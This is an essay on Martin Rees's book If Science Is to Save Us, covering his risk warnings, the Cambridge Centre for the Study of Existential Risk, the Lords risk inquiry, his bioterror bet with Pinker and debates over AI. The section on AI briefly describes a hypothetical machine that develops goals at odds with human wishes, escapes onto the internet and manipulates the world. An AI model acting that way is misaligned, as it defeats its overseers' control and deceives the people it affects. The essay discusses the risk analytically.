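# Martin Rees's If Science Is to Save Us (2022): its arguments, its reception and its links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

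## Rees's warnings and the founding of the Cambridge centre, 1970s to 2021

*If Science Is to Save Us* is a short book by the British astrophysicist Martin Rees, published by Polity Press in September 2022. Rees argues that humanity needs science to get through this century safely, and that scientists, governments and the public will have to change how they organise and use it. He includes technology and engineering in "science". The first of the four chapters sets out three "mega-challenges": food, energy and climate; biotechnology; and AI with the networks around it. The others cover scientists themselves, the institutions they work in, and how countries educate and support them.

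Rees, born in York in 1942, took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1967 and made his name with work on quasars, black holes and the formation of galaxies. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. Since 2005 he has sat in the House of Lords without a party. He is not a specialist in viruses or computers, and he writes in the preface to *If Science is to Save Us* that the book covers themes on which he "can't claim special expertise".

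### Two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

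The first definition is close to the one used by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre that Rees co-founded in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then its executive director, told the journalist Richard Sergay that the centre concentrates on dangers of human origin because human power over the planet has grown, first with nuclear weapons and now with biotechnology, AI and the scale of resource use. Very large asteroid impacts and volcanic super-eruptions, he explained, are rare, and nothing suggests that they are becoming more frequent.

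Rees makes the same argument in the book's introduction. He writes that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species can decide the future of the whole biosphere. The worst threats, he says, are now "caused (or at least aggravated)" by humanity. The words in brackets extend the claim to natural viruses that do their damage through a tightly connected world.

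The rarity of natural disasters is good evidence that the natural risk in any one century is low. Rees has always relied on the history of the Cold War to argue that the human-made risk is high, since the rarity of natural disasters is no evidence of that.

### Rotblat and Pugwash

In the 1970s Rees took part in the Pugwash conferences, then one of the few places where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could meet. Their leading figure was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist. In *Dark Material* (2006), a lecture in Rotblat's memory, Rees said that Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project only to make sure that Hitler did not get the weapon first, and left when that danger faded, the only scientist at Los Alamos to do so. In 1955 Rotblat encouraged Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons, which Einstein signed a week before his death. The conferences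 grew out of that manifesto and took their name from the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met. Rees credits them with easing the way to the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and the later treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. That is an admirer's judgement, and the effect of informal talks is hard to measure, though Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation jointly won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

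Other veterans of the bomb project had started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose cover clock shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. Rees admired this generation but found its experience unsettling. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later wrote that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". Solly Zuckerman, long the British government's chief scientific adviser, blamed the momentum of the arms race on technicians in the weapons laboratories who kept coming up with new ideas.

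In the same lecture Rees explained why he thought the new century would be harder to manage. Governments can watch the large, specialised facilities needed to build a nuclear weapon, but biological and cyber attacks do not require such facilities. He expected millions of people to have access to the techniques for these attacks.

### The even odds of *Our Final Century*

Rees had already made this case at length in *Our Final Century* (2003). He put a question mark after the title, but the British publisher removed it and the American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*. Many later summaries wrongly report that Rees gave humanity an even chance of going extinct by 2100.

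In the book, Rees gave "our present civilisation on earth" an even chance at best of lasting until 2100, as Crispin Tickell quoted him in a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003). When an interviewer pressed him on this for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees said he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". He had in mind a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. The figure is therefore an estimate of global catastrophic risk. Part of that risk would be existential if a collapse turned out to be permanent, but Rees did not estimate that part in these statements.

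Readers had some excuse for mistaking Rees's odds for the odds of human extinction. The edition that Tickell reviewed was subtitled *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and CSER's page on *Our Final Century* gives two subtitles, one asking whether civilisation will survive and the other whether the human race will. A longer quotation in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists* follows the odds with a warning that technology could foreclose life's "human and post-human future", which suggests extinction but gives no odds for it. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, reviewing the book for the *Literary Review*, began with humankind's chance of surviving the century, then added a qualification about avoiding major catastrophes.

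Joel Primack (2012), reviewing Rees's later book *From Here to Infinity*, called the number a conjecture that took all risks into account, and added that Rees was surprised how many colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely. Rees told Vision that the odds showed him to be "very open-minded" about which way things would go. In the 2006 lecture he seems to have given a similar figure for a single scenario, a new nuclear stand-off between superpowers that leaders handle worse than the Cuban crisis. If the probability of one hazard is nearly 50 per cent, the total for all of them ought to be much higher. The number is probably best read as a sign of Rees's refusal to be reassured, rather than as a forecast that anyone could check.

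Rees explained his reasoning in an essay for *Times Higher Education* shortly before the book came out. He imagined millions of people who each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's malice or mistake would be enough to set it off. If a million people had such power, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. Rees doubted that the world would ever get that far, since so unstable a situation might collapse first, like a very high house of cards. He expected that millions of people would sooner become able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. After enough repetitions, with everyone aware that nobody could prevent the next one, society "corrodes and regresses". This gradual decline fits what he told Vision better than it fits the subtitles.

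Tickell had more faith in human ingenuity, at least once people recognise a problem. He also thought that strict control of scientists' work would be practical only in a few cases. Rees conceded the difficulty, telling Vision that worldwide enforcement would be "very hard". Tickell also wanted more in the book about natural hazards, including new diseases such as AIDS and SARS, and Covid-19 has made that look like a good criticism.

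### The Reith Lectures and *On the Future*

In 2010 Rees gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, and turned them into *From Here to Infinity*. In the book he worries about what citizens understand as well as about the threats themselves. Primack, who has written two papers with Rees and is sympathetic to him, highlights his complaint that people fret over carcinogens in food and low-level radiation while they are "in denial" about rare events with enormous consequences. Rees's examples of such events were the recent financial crash and lethal pandemics. He also said that he saw no scientific obstacle to a sustainable world after 2050, but that politics and the gap between what is possible and what actually happens stood in the way.

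Rees also describes that gap in the introduction to the 2022 book, calling it "huge" and "widening". In the preface, he thanks the BBC for permission to use updated material from the lectures in chapter 2, which covers what scientists are like and how their ideas reach the public.

*On the Future* (2018) returned to the dangers of nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. Rees called for stronger international institutions to deal with them and dismissed the idea that people could escape the Earth's problems by settling other planets. In a *Sunday Times* interview about the book, which CSER excerpted, he predicted a "bumpy ride" through the century and said that people would be lucky to avoid at least some catastrophic setbacks. He used the phrase again in the introduction to *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022), by which time he had been giving much the same warning for nearly twenty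 years.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER began with a chance meeting between Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. Tallinn told Price that in pessimistic moments he rated an AI accident as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone from inside the industry thought this, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees. The University of Cambridge announced their proposal in November 2012, and the Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) gave 2013 as the launch date.

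Price argued for the centre without relying on any particular forecast. He granted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, but thought this was itself a danger, because researchers could neglect a real risk that did not seem respectable. An old university could make such work respectable. He wanted to put a little intellectual effort into "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones".

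Price and Tallinn came to the subject through AI, but from the start the centre also covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the economist Partha Dasgupta and the biologist Bill Sutherland guided the work on species loss, Rees advised on engineered pathogens and bioweapons, and Price, Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew attention to the problem of AI systems that people could not control. He said that AI at the time was not capable enough to threaten humanity with catastrophe, and that the centre's job was to think ahead. Researchers worked out how a technology might develop and who might use it, then looked for steps that would "nudge things in a better direction". He thought it irresponsible to study the risks without also studying the benefits.

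Much of this work meant bringing people together, and CSER held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies. Some of its researchers and their colleagues chose twenty emerging issues in biological engineering with the help of about thirty European and American experts, and presented the results in 2017 to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2016 the centre launched a sister institute for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Price. It also helped to set up a cross-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, where Rees already had a seat.

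### The Lords inquiry of 2020 and 2021

Rees used that seat during the pandemic. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) lists "Risk assessment and risk planning" as his proposal for a special inquiry. In October 2020 the Lords appointed a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, with Lord Arbuthnot as chair and Rees among its twelve members. The committee heard 85 witnesses and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021.

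The committee considered a broader range of risks than CSER. It defined an extreme risk as an event that would do widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, so a long national blackout could qualify. It found that the country was unprepared for Covid-19, even though other countries had admired the British system of risk management and ministers had ranked a pandemic in the top tier of security risks for a decade. The government had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

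The committee traced the failure to several habits:

- Officials judged risks over a two-year horizon, which hides slow dangers and unlikely ones.
- They planned for each risk separately, although one failure can set off others.
- They kept too much secret, even from the local bodies that would have to respond.
- Treasury rules on discounting favoured short-term gains over spending on prevention.

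The Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire, one of the report's cases, met every legal requirement but was still unsafe. Its spillway should have withstood a flood expected once in 10,000 years, but in 2019 it partly collapsed in one expected about once in a century, and 1,500 people had to leave their homes.

The members asked for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, and for regular exercises that include ministers. They wanted the main assessment to look five years ahead, or fifteen for slow or unlikely risks, and to be published except where national security forbids it. They also wanted officials to rank risks by the country's vulnerability as well as by likelihood, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely many of them are. That reasoning is somewhat at odds with the best-known sentence in *Our Final Century*, in which Rees put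 the odds of civilisation surviving the century at no better than fifty-fifty.

The report is not independent confirmation of what Rees and CSER had been saying, because Rees declared his research at CSER as an interest, two other members (Lord Browne and Lord Triesman) were visiting researchers there, and Simon Beard of CSER gave evidence. But most of the findings concern how British government works and rest on testimony from emergency planners, insurers, engineers and soldiers, who had no stake in the centre's ideas.

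The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report. When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, Rees welcomed a new government framework with a head of resilience, an annual statement to Parliament and a national programme of exercises (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). He still wanted a statutory body that could check ministers' claims, and planning perhaps twenty years ahead.

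### From the centre's concerns to the book's

Rees wrote *If Science Is to Save Us* after an editor at Polity persuaded him that there was room for an accessible work on these themes. It is not a CSER publication, but its first chapter is about the centre's subjects: damage to the climate and to other species, engineered organisms, and AI. In the introduction, Rees makes many of the same points as the Lords report: Covid-19 is a "wake-up call", failures cascade from one sector or country to the next, and politicians neglect dangers that will probably arrive after they have left office. He wants scientists to help governments decide which "scary scenarios" they can dismiss as science fiction and how to avoid the serious ones, much as CSER set out to do. Nuclear war, his original concern, is not one of the three mega-challenges, though he writes that it "still looms over us".

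The book's new material is mostly in the other three chapters. CSER divided its work largely by hazard, whereas Rees now asks who becomes a scientist and why, how academies and advisers reach governments, whether prizes do more harm than good, where research is best done, and what schools teach everyone else. These questions follow from his starting point, though a few may also reflect his grievances as a former President of the Royal Society. If the worst dangers now come from what people do with science, then the way a country trains its scientists, listens to them and argues with them affects how large those dangers become.

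## The dangers the book describes: climate, biotechnology and AI

Rees opens chapter 1, "Global Mega-challenges", with two lessons from Covid-19. A catastrophe in one region can spread to every other, and international science can provide a remedy, as it did with vaccines. He then lists three mega-challenges, each of which pairs a hope for technology with a fear. He wants food and energy for more people without ruining the climate and the living world. He wants the medical and agricultural benefits of biotechnology without its ethical and security dangers. He also wants AI and its networks to transform the economy, although their failures could spread worldwide.

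### Population, food and biodiversity

About 7.8 billion people were alive when Rees wrote, twice as many as in the 1960s. He starts with dire forecasts that proved wrong, made by the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1968 and in 1972 by the Club of Rome, a group that studied the limits to economic growth. Better crops allowed food production to keep pace with population. Rees attributes the worst recent famines, in Afghanistan, Yemen and Ethiopia, mainly to conflict and poor distribution. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from around 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent.

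Population growth has slowed, and in most countries women now have fewer than the 2.1 children each that would keep numbers steady. The world's population should still reach about 9 billion by 2050, because so many people in poorer countries are young and have yet to start families. Rees (2021) wrote in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* that if African families stay large, the continent could have 4 billion people by 2100 and the world 11 billion.

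Rees says that food production must double again by 2050. Going from 7.8 to 9 billion people is a rise of only about 15 per cent, so most of the extra food would be needed to meet his other condition, that people in the Global South should become as well nourished as most Europeans and North Americans. The figure is therefore partly a moral target. Doubling production between 2022 and 2050 would require growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, with less spare land and water than during the last doubling, which took 50 years at about 1.4 per cent a year. The target would be easier to reach if rich countries changed their diets, and Rees says that the world cannot eat as much beef as Americans do now.

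His remedies are mostly technical: genetically modified crops, farming that disturbs the soil less and uses less water, better irrigation, and refrigeration to cut waste. He also suggests food made from insects, and artificial meat, though he describes the plant-based burgers already on sale as "clever or exotic cookery" rather than laboratory science.

The same remedies are meant to protect other species. If yields do not rise, farmers will clear more forest and fishing fleets will take more from the sea. Rees therefore sees intensive agriculture as a way to save wild habitat, which many environmentalists would dispute. Higher yields do not guarantee that result, since they also make farming more profitable and give people a reason to clear more land, so the forest still needs protection.

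### Climate and energy

Rees calls climate change a potential "global fever" and compares it to a slow-motion version of Covid-19. Both harm poor people in poor countries the most. He thinks climate change and environmental decline may do more damage later this century than a pandemic would, and that the damage may be irreversible.

The harm from climate change is slow and much of it will occur abroad, so politicians focused on the next election have little reason to spend money on preventing it. In Palladium's *The Institutions of Science With Lord Martin Rees*, an interview about the book, Rees recalled quoting Jean-Claude Juncker, the former president of the European Commission, who said that politicians know what to do but not how to win re-election afterwards. Rees is therefore interested in public campaigns, which might change what voters reward.

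In the introduction, Rees says that "we should be evangelists for new technology, not luddites". In *Why AI could be our best soldier*, an article for Science Focus, he wanted technically advanced countries to expand research into every form of low-carbon energy, and into storage and distribution. Rich countries could then reach net zero, and poorer ones could adopt clean energy without first building a fossil-fuel economy.

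This fits his diagnosis, because today's voters give up much less to fund research than to pay a high carbon tax. But research only makes clean power an option. Governments and companies still have to build the new plants and close the old ones, and short-term political thinking is again a problem at that stage.

Rees told Palladium that he favours research into improved nuclear reactors. He also discussed geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, which he called a "Plan B" in case emissions do not fall and warming becomes drastic. Campaigners in Canada opposed even related experiments, while others wanted to learn whether geoengineering would work before anyone needed it. Rees considered this a legitimate controversy and did not take a side.

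### Biotechnology

Rees writes in the book's introduction that gene sequencing is a million times cheaper than it was 20 years ago. He gives his fullest account of what this might lead to in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a New Statesman essay he wrote with Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist known for his books on the decline of violence and poverty. In the book's preface, Rees thanks Pinker for a collaboration that influenced his treatment of some topics.

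The two men are relaxed about some biotechnology that alarms other people. They think "designer babies" are a remote prospect, because traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect, and a gene that helps slightly in one way may raise the risk of cancer or epilepsy. They also point out that more than 300 million Americans have eaten genetically modified crops for two decades without harm.

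Rees worries much more about pathogens. In 2011 two research groups, one Dutch and one American, showed that it was surprisingly easy to make H5N1 influenza more virulent and more transmissible. Defenders of such "gain-of-function" experiments said they would help the world prepare vaccines before nature produced the same mutations. Critics thought the danger of an escape or a theft outweighed that benefit. The American government stopped funding the work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could make smallpox too.

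Such work needs only small-scale equipment that also has peaceful uses, and hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens. One of them could release a pathogen by accident, as happened in 2007, when a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. Rees and Pinker expect governments and most terrorist groups to avoid a deliberate release, since nobody can control where a disease spreads. They most fear a skilled loner who does not care who dies. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that nobody should do certain experiments. Rees and Pinker doubt that such an agreement would hold now that the field is global and more commercial. They expect worldwide enforcement to be about as poor as it is for drug and tax laws.

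The risk from a loner is the less convincing half of Rees's warning about biotechnology. GovAI's policy report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely at present. It also describes how AI might weaken those barriers, for instance by teaching laboratory skills that people now learn only through practice. If that happens, AI, Rees's third mega-challenge, will make biotechnology, his second, more dangerous.

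### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees had already bet money on this fear on the website Long Bets. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400 to go to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

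Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are rare but not astronomically so. He still thought people exaggerate the odds, because the public treats pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen by a given date. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. The record of bioterrorism supported his view, as the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people.

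Rees replied that averages mislead when one event can outweigh decades of progress, as a market crash can wipe out years of gains. He answered the argument from history by saying that a clean record is weak evidence about a capability that is new and spreading. Pinker's count of would-be murderers has no bearing on accidents, which depend on how many laboratories do risky work and how careful they are.

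Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties, but the wager excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed at once to wait, because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

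In The Spectator in December 2024, Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both Rees and Pinker, described how the bet was settled. The two had agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. In a letter in reply, *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that they had adopted an existing question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). It resolved as "No", so Pinker won on the terms both men had accepted.

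Ridley thought this was a poor test. After going through the agencies, he concluded that bureaucratic inertia or politics would keep all of them quiet. An agency's silence is indeed very weak evidence of where a virus came from. Although Pinker won, he told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees, who lost, also thought the odds had "tilted" towards a leak.

Official opinion has split since then. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that this judgement rested on fresh analysis rather than new evidence, and that the agency still considered both origins plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. Neither body is a public health agency, so neither would have counted even before the deadline. But 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's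 expert group on new pathogens wrote in *COVID's origins* (Nature, 2026) that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source, though not with certainty. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the argument flared up again in July 2026, when the diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former American infectious disease chief, became public.

The expert group's judgement deserves more weight than the White House page, since it comes from scientists who spent nearly three and a half years on the question. But nobody can yet say whether Rees's prediction came true.

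Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the yearly odds of a biological disaster, because it would have been only one outcome. Rees's supporting argument is easier to judge. He wrote on Long Bets that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. If GovAI is right about the barriers that remain, that estimate was much too high, at least for people working alone.

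The dispute also shows that regulators will struggle to learn from accidents or hold anyone responsible if investigators cannot establish whether the worst pandemic in a century began in a laboratory. Rees's warnings tend to pass over this difficulty. He told Ridley he hoped the world would never find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between America and China. His fear is understandable, but his hope is hard to reconcile with the book's call for informed public debate.

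### Computers, robots and AI

In his third mega-challenge, Rees hopes that AI, computer networks and social media will transform society, but warns that they are vulnerable to "malfunctions (natural or malicious)" that could cascade globally. The near-term danger is therefore that systems will break or that people will attack or misuse them, and that the harm will spread because so much else depends on the same networks. He also asks in the introduction how far AI should invade people's privacy, and whether they will accept a machine's decisions on things that matter to them.

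In the Science Focus article, Rees also discusses AI's economic effects. He expects AI to supplement, if not replace, accountants, programmers, diagnosticians and even surgeons, while plumbers and gardeners will be among the hardest workers to automate. He expects a few multinational companies to hold records of people's movements, health and spending, and says power is already shifting to them from governments. He wants governments to redistribute the wealth AI creates and use some of it to employ far more carers, with better pay and status. He also expects AI to manage complicated networks better than people can, which would be a benefit but would deepen the dependence that worries him.

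Rees treats machines that surpass humans more as a subject for speculation than as a policy problem. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argued that people who disagree about such machines mostly disagree about how soon they will arrive. In the 2022 book's introduction, he writes that the Sun has six billion years of fuel left and that the beings who watch it die, whether organic or electronic, will differ from us more than we differ from a bug. In Science Focus he imagines, with evident pleasure, settlers on Mars redesigning themselves and their successors becoming inorganic minds in deep space.

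In a post on the Science Museum's blog, Rees also considered a more immediate version of the danger, in which a machine develops goals at odds with human wishes, gets into the internet and manipulates the rest of the world from there. He reported that some specialists took this seriously and others thought it premature. The Irish Times (2022), summarising Rees's book, included the unregulated growth of AI among the ways science could end human life, a much stronger claim than the wording of the third mega-challenge. In a later interview on the podcast Keen On America, Rees was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and more afraid of engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks.

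The book came out two months before ChatGPT, and some parts of its account of AI have held up better than others. Rees called the three mega-challenges interlinked, and GovAI's concern about AI that coaches people in laboratory work involves both biotechnology and AI.

He was also right that programming would be among the jobs most affected by AI, though he gave little indication of how quickly this would happen. Within four years of the book's publication, programmers were routinely handing whole tasks to AI.

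Rees's scheme is least suited to a capable system that escapes its developers' control with nothing broken and no attacker involved. "Malfunctions (natural or malicious)" describes that problem poorly. Keen On America contrasted Rees with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, who is much more worried about losing control of AI. Rees's scepticism about a takeover may yet prove right, but the leading developers now test their own models for signs of such behaviour, so they at least no longer treat it as a matter for the far future.

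### Avoiding doom

The chapter's last section is called "Avoiding doom", and much of Rees's advice there depends on precaution, which means making sacrifices now to guard against a severe harm whose probability is low or unknown. He gave Palladium the example of mad cow disease, which he thought he had also used in the book. When the disease was new, scientists did not understand the kind of infection that caused it. In Rees's telling, the British government's scientific adviser expected about 100 human deaths but, if ministers asked, could not honestly say that the chance of a million deaths was below 1 per cent. The government took precautions that looked excessive in retrospect, including a ban on beef on the bone, and Rees thinks it was right to do so.

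A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths means an expected 10,000 deaths, a hundred times the adviser's central figure of 100. If 1 per cent was a fair estimate, ministers would have been foolish to plan only for the central figure.

The adviser had only declined to say that the chance was lower than 1 per cent, however, and had not estimated it at 1 per cent. He did not know the true chance, which could have been one in a million. The two figures are equal if the chance was one in 10,000, because a million possible deaths then also amount to 100 expected deaths. Rees's comparison therefore holds unless 1 per cent was more than a hundred times too high. It also leaves out how many deaths the ban could prevent. If most of the people at risk had already eaten infected meat, stopping sales would have prevented only a small part of the 10,000 expected deaths.

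Rees compares such measures to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house didn't burn down. The comparison is a fair answer to people who call a precaution wasteful just because the disaster never came. But a government can't use it to work out how much to spend, because insurers set premiums from long records of fires, and a new disease has no such records. On its own, the argument would also justify banning almost anything, since someone can nearly always imagine a way for it to cause a million deaths that nobody can confidently rule out.

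Rees does not apply it that widely. He and Pinker regret Europe's severe restrictions on genetically modified crops, and they fear that proof of a laboratory leak would bring in "crippling, overbroad regulation" and slow progress against disease. But they support tighter security and independent monitoring for laboratories that study lethal pathogens. They seem to treat the two cases differently because people have eaten the crops safely for two decades and the world needs them, whereas better locks and inspections cost little compared with a pandemic. The examples of beef and fire insurance give little guidance on the hard cases, which are research programmes in biology or AI that might bring large benefits but whose worst outcome nobody can quantify.

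## What the book asks of scientists, governments and schools

Chapters 2 to 4 of *If Science Is to Save Us* are largely about who should decide which precautions are worth taking, and how scientists can help them. Rees outlines these chapters in the book's introduction and gives much of the detail in interviews and articles.

Rees argues that scientists have a duty to speak up because they are often the first to see what their work could do, but that the right to decide belongs to citizens and politicians. Politicians neglect slow or global threats unless voters care about them, so scientists have to reach the voters. That works only if voters know some science, and if talented people still want to become scientists.

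### The duties of scientists

In the introduction, Rees writes that scientists have "an obligation to promote beneficial applications of their work". In a Salon article, *We're in a race between science education and catastrophe*, he adds that they should resist unethical or threatening uses, alert politicians when necessary, and work with the media and campaigners. His models are the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then tried to control it.

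This duty is hard to carry out because researchers often can't tell where their work will lead, and they can't choose who uses a result once they publish it. Mathematicians faced this problem in 2026. In the Leiden Declaration, a working group of 17 objected to companies selling AI models for warfare and mass surveillance, and to the use of mathematicians' work to help train such systems without their consent (The Next Web, 2026). Only 37 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the declaration can't bind any company, but it meets Rees's standard that scientists should object and explain why.

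Rees wants politicians to weigh expert advice on a policy against what the public will accept and the harm it could do to people and the economy. An epidemiologist can estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, but has no special authority on how much schooling children should lose for it. Rees told Palladium that scientists should explain their uncertainty to politicians and then let them decide.

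### Reaching politicians through voters

Rees doubts that private advice about distant dangers does much good. He told Palladium that politicians have urgent problems and won't take much notice of an adviser who asks them to worry about the long term. In the book's introduction, he says that governments will not prioritise future generations without "a clamour from voters". So he tells scientists to work with campaign groups, write blogs and journalism, and enlist "charismatic individuals" to amplify their message.

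Rees named four people to Palladium who he thinks have made the public more willing to accept laws that favour clean energy: Pope Francis, the broadcaster David Attenborough, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. He believes few scientists can sway the public like this themselves, though the astronomer Carl Sagan could.

Rees's favourite example is plastic pollution. Attenborough's programmes showed millions of British viewers fish with stomachs full of plastic and an albatross coughing up plastic for its chicks. Britain then banned plastic drinking straws and similar items. In an interview with Ian Tucker (2019) for the *Observer*, Rees gave some credit to Michael Gove, the minister responsible, but said Gove would not have acted without Attenborough's influence.

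That is plausible, but plastic straws were an easy case. The ban cost voters almost nothing, whereas cutting carbon emissions costs far more. Camera crews could also film the victims, which is impossible for a pandemic that hasn't happened yet. Public pressure can also produce policies that Rees regrets, such as the restrictions on genetically modified crops that European campaigners helped bring about.

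Rees also seems to underrate direct advice. Voters can make a minister want to act, but the minister needs experts to work out how much vaccine to stockpile. The precautions against mad cow disease, which Rees defends, rested on what a scientific adviser could honestly tell ministers. The Lords committee on which he sat addressed its proposals to the government. Even the Pope's intervention on climate change owed something to a private conversation. Rees helped the economist Partha Dasgupta organise a Vatican workshop on the subject in 2014, after which Dasgupta urged Francis in person to speak about it. Scientists probably need both public pressure, which matters most when a policy is expensive, and expert advice, which matters most when it is complicated.

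A famous person's support also guarantees very little. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the King summoned leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026 to discuss keeping AI under human control. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced no commitments. Rees's theory gives no reason to expect more, since company executives don't have to win elections. Any effect would have to come later, through voters who heard the warning and governments that responded to them.

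### When an academy should take sides

Rees suggests in the book that when the science behind a political question is controversial, a scientist may do better to speak as a citizen, without claiming scientific authority. When Palladium's interviewer raised this idea, Rees gave geoengineering as an example but did not explain how to decide when a scientist should speak only as a citizen.

Rees supports research into improved nuclear reactors, and says so under his own name. But as President of the Royal Society, he thought the Society should take no collective view on whether to build nuclear power stations, because opinion was roughly equally split among both experts and everyone else. A physicist can say with authority how a reactor works, but whether the country should build one also depends on cost and on what risks people will accept, and on those questions a physicist has no more authority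 than any other voter.

Rees still wants academies to be active. Rees (2015) argued in a lecture that scientists are too disengaged from politics, and that this makes academies "more important than ever". He told Palladium that academies should assess the science, set out policy options, make recommendations within their expertise and comment on what schools teach. They should avoid positions that are party-political or that many people would find ethically dubious.

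However, a few dissenters cannot veto a statement. In Rees's time, a collective statement needed the approval of the Society's Council, made up of its officers and 18 elected members. On that basis, the Society endorsed the UK's Climate Change Act, which committed the country to major cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, although some of the Society's roughly 1,000 UK-based members objected.

The Act is a policy, and no measurement can show how much people today should pay to protect people in 2100. Rees's rule therefore lets an academy endorse policies as well as report facts. The Society could support the Act because experts largely agreed about it, and stay neutral on nuclear power because they were divided.

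### The call for an AI emergency

According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, all mathematicians, wrote to its President, Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026 to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. By the next day almost 200 researchers had signed. Nurse, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, had endorsed Rees's book, commending its case for making science integral to "political decision making".

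Kovalenko (2026) explains the signatories' reasoning in *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI*, a Ukrainian summary of the dispute. An OpenAI model had produced a result connected with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The signatories thought that the best models already matched leading mathematicians in many areas and might soon surpass them. They concluded that people should also take warnings about cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and biological agents seriously. They asked the Society to declare an emergency and to press that judgement on the government and the media, but proposed no moratorium or plan for regulation.

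In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the mathematician Ben Green (2026) explained why his colleagues had spoken up, arguing that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. Many people suspect that talk of existential risk is hype from AI companies, and the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its authors has any significant involvement with those companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he had worked with the industry.

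Most of the letter passes Rees's test. The Society is well qualified to judge what AI can do in mathematics. The inference from AI's ability in mathematics to its ability with weapons and pathogens is less secure, since a model that proves theorems may still be poor at laboratory work, but the Society also has biologists and computer scientists who could check it. The request is not party-political, and the signatories avoided one of the most divisive policy questions by leaving out a moratorium.

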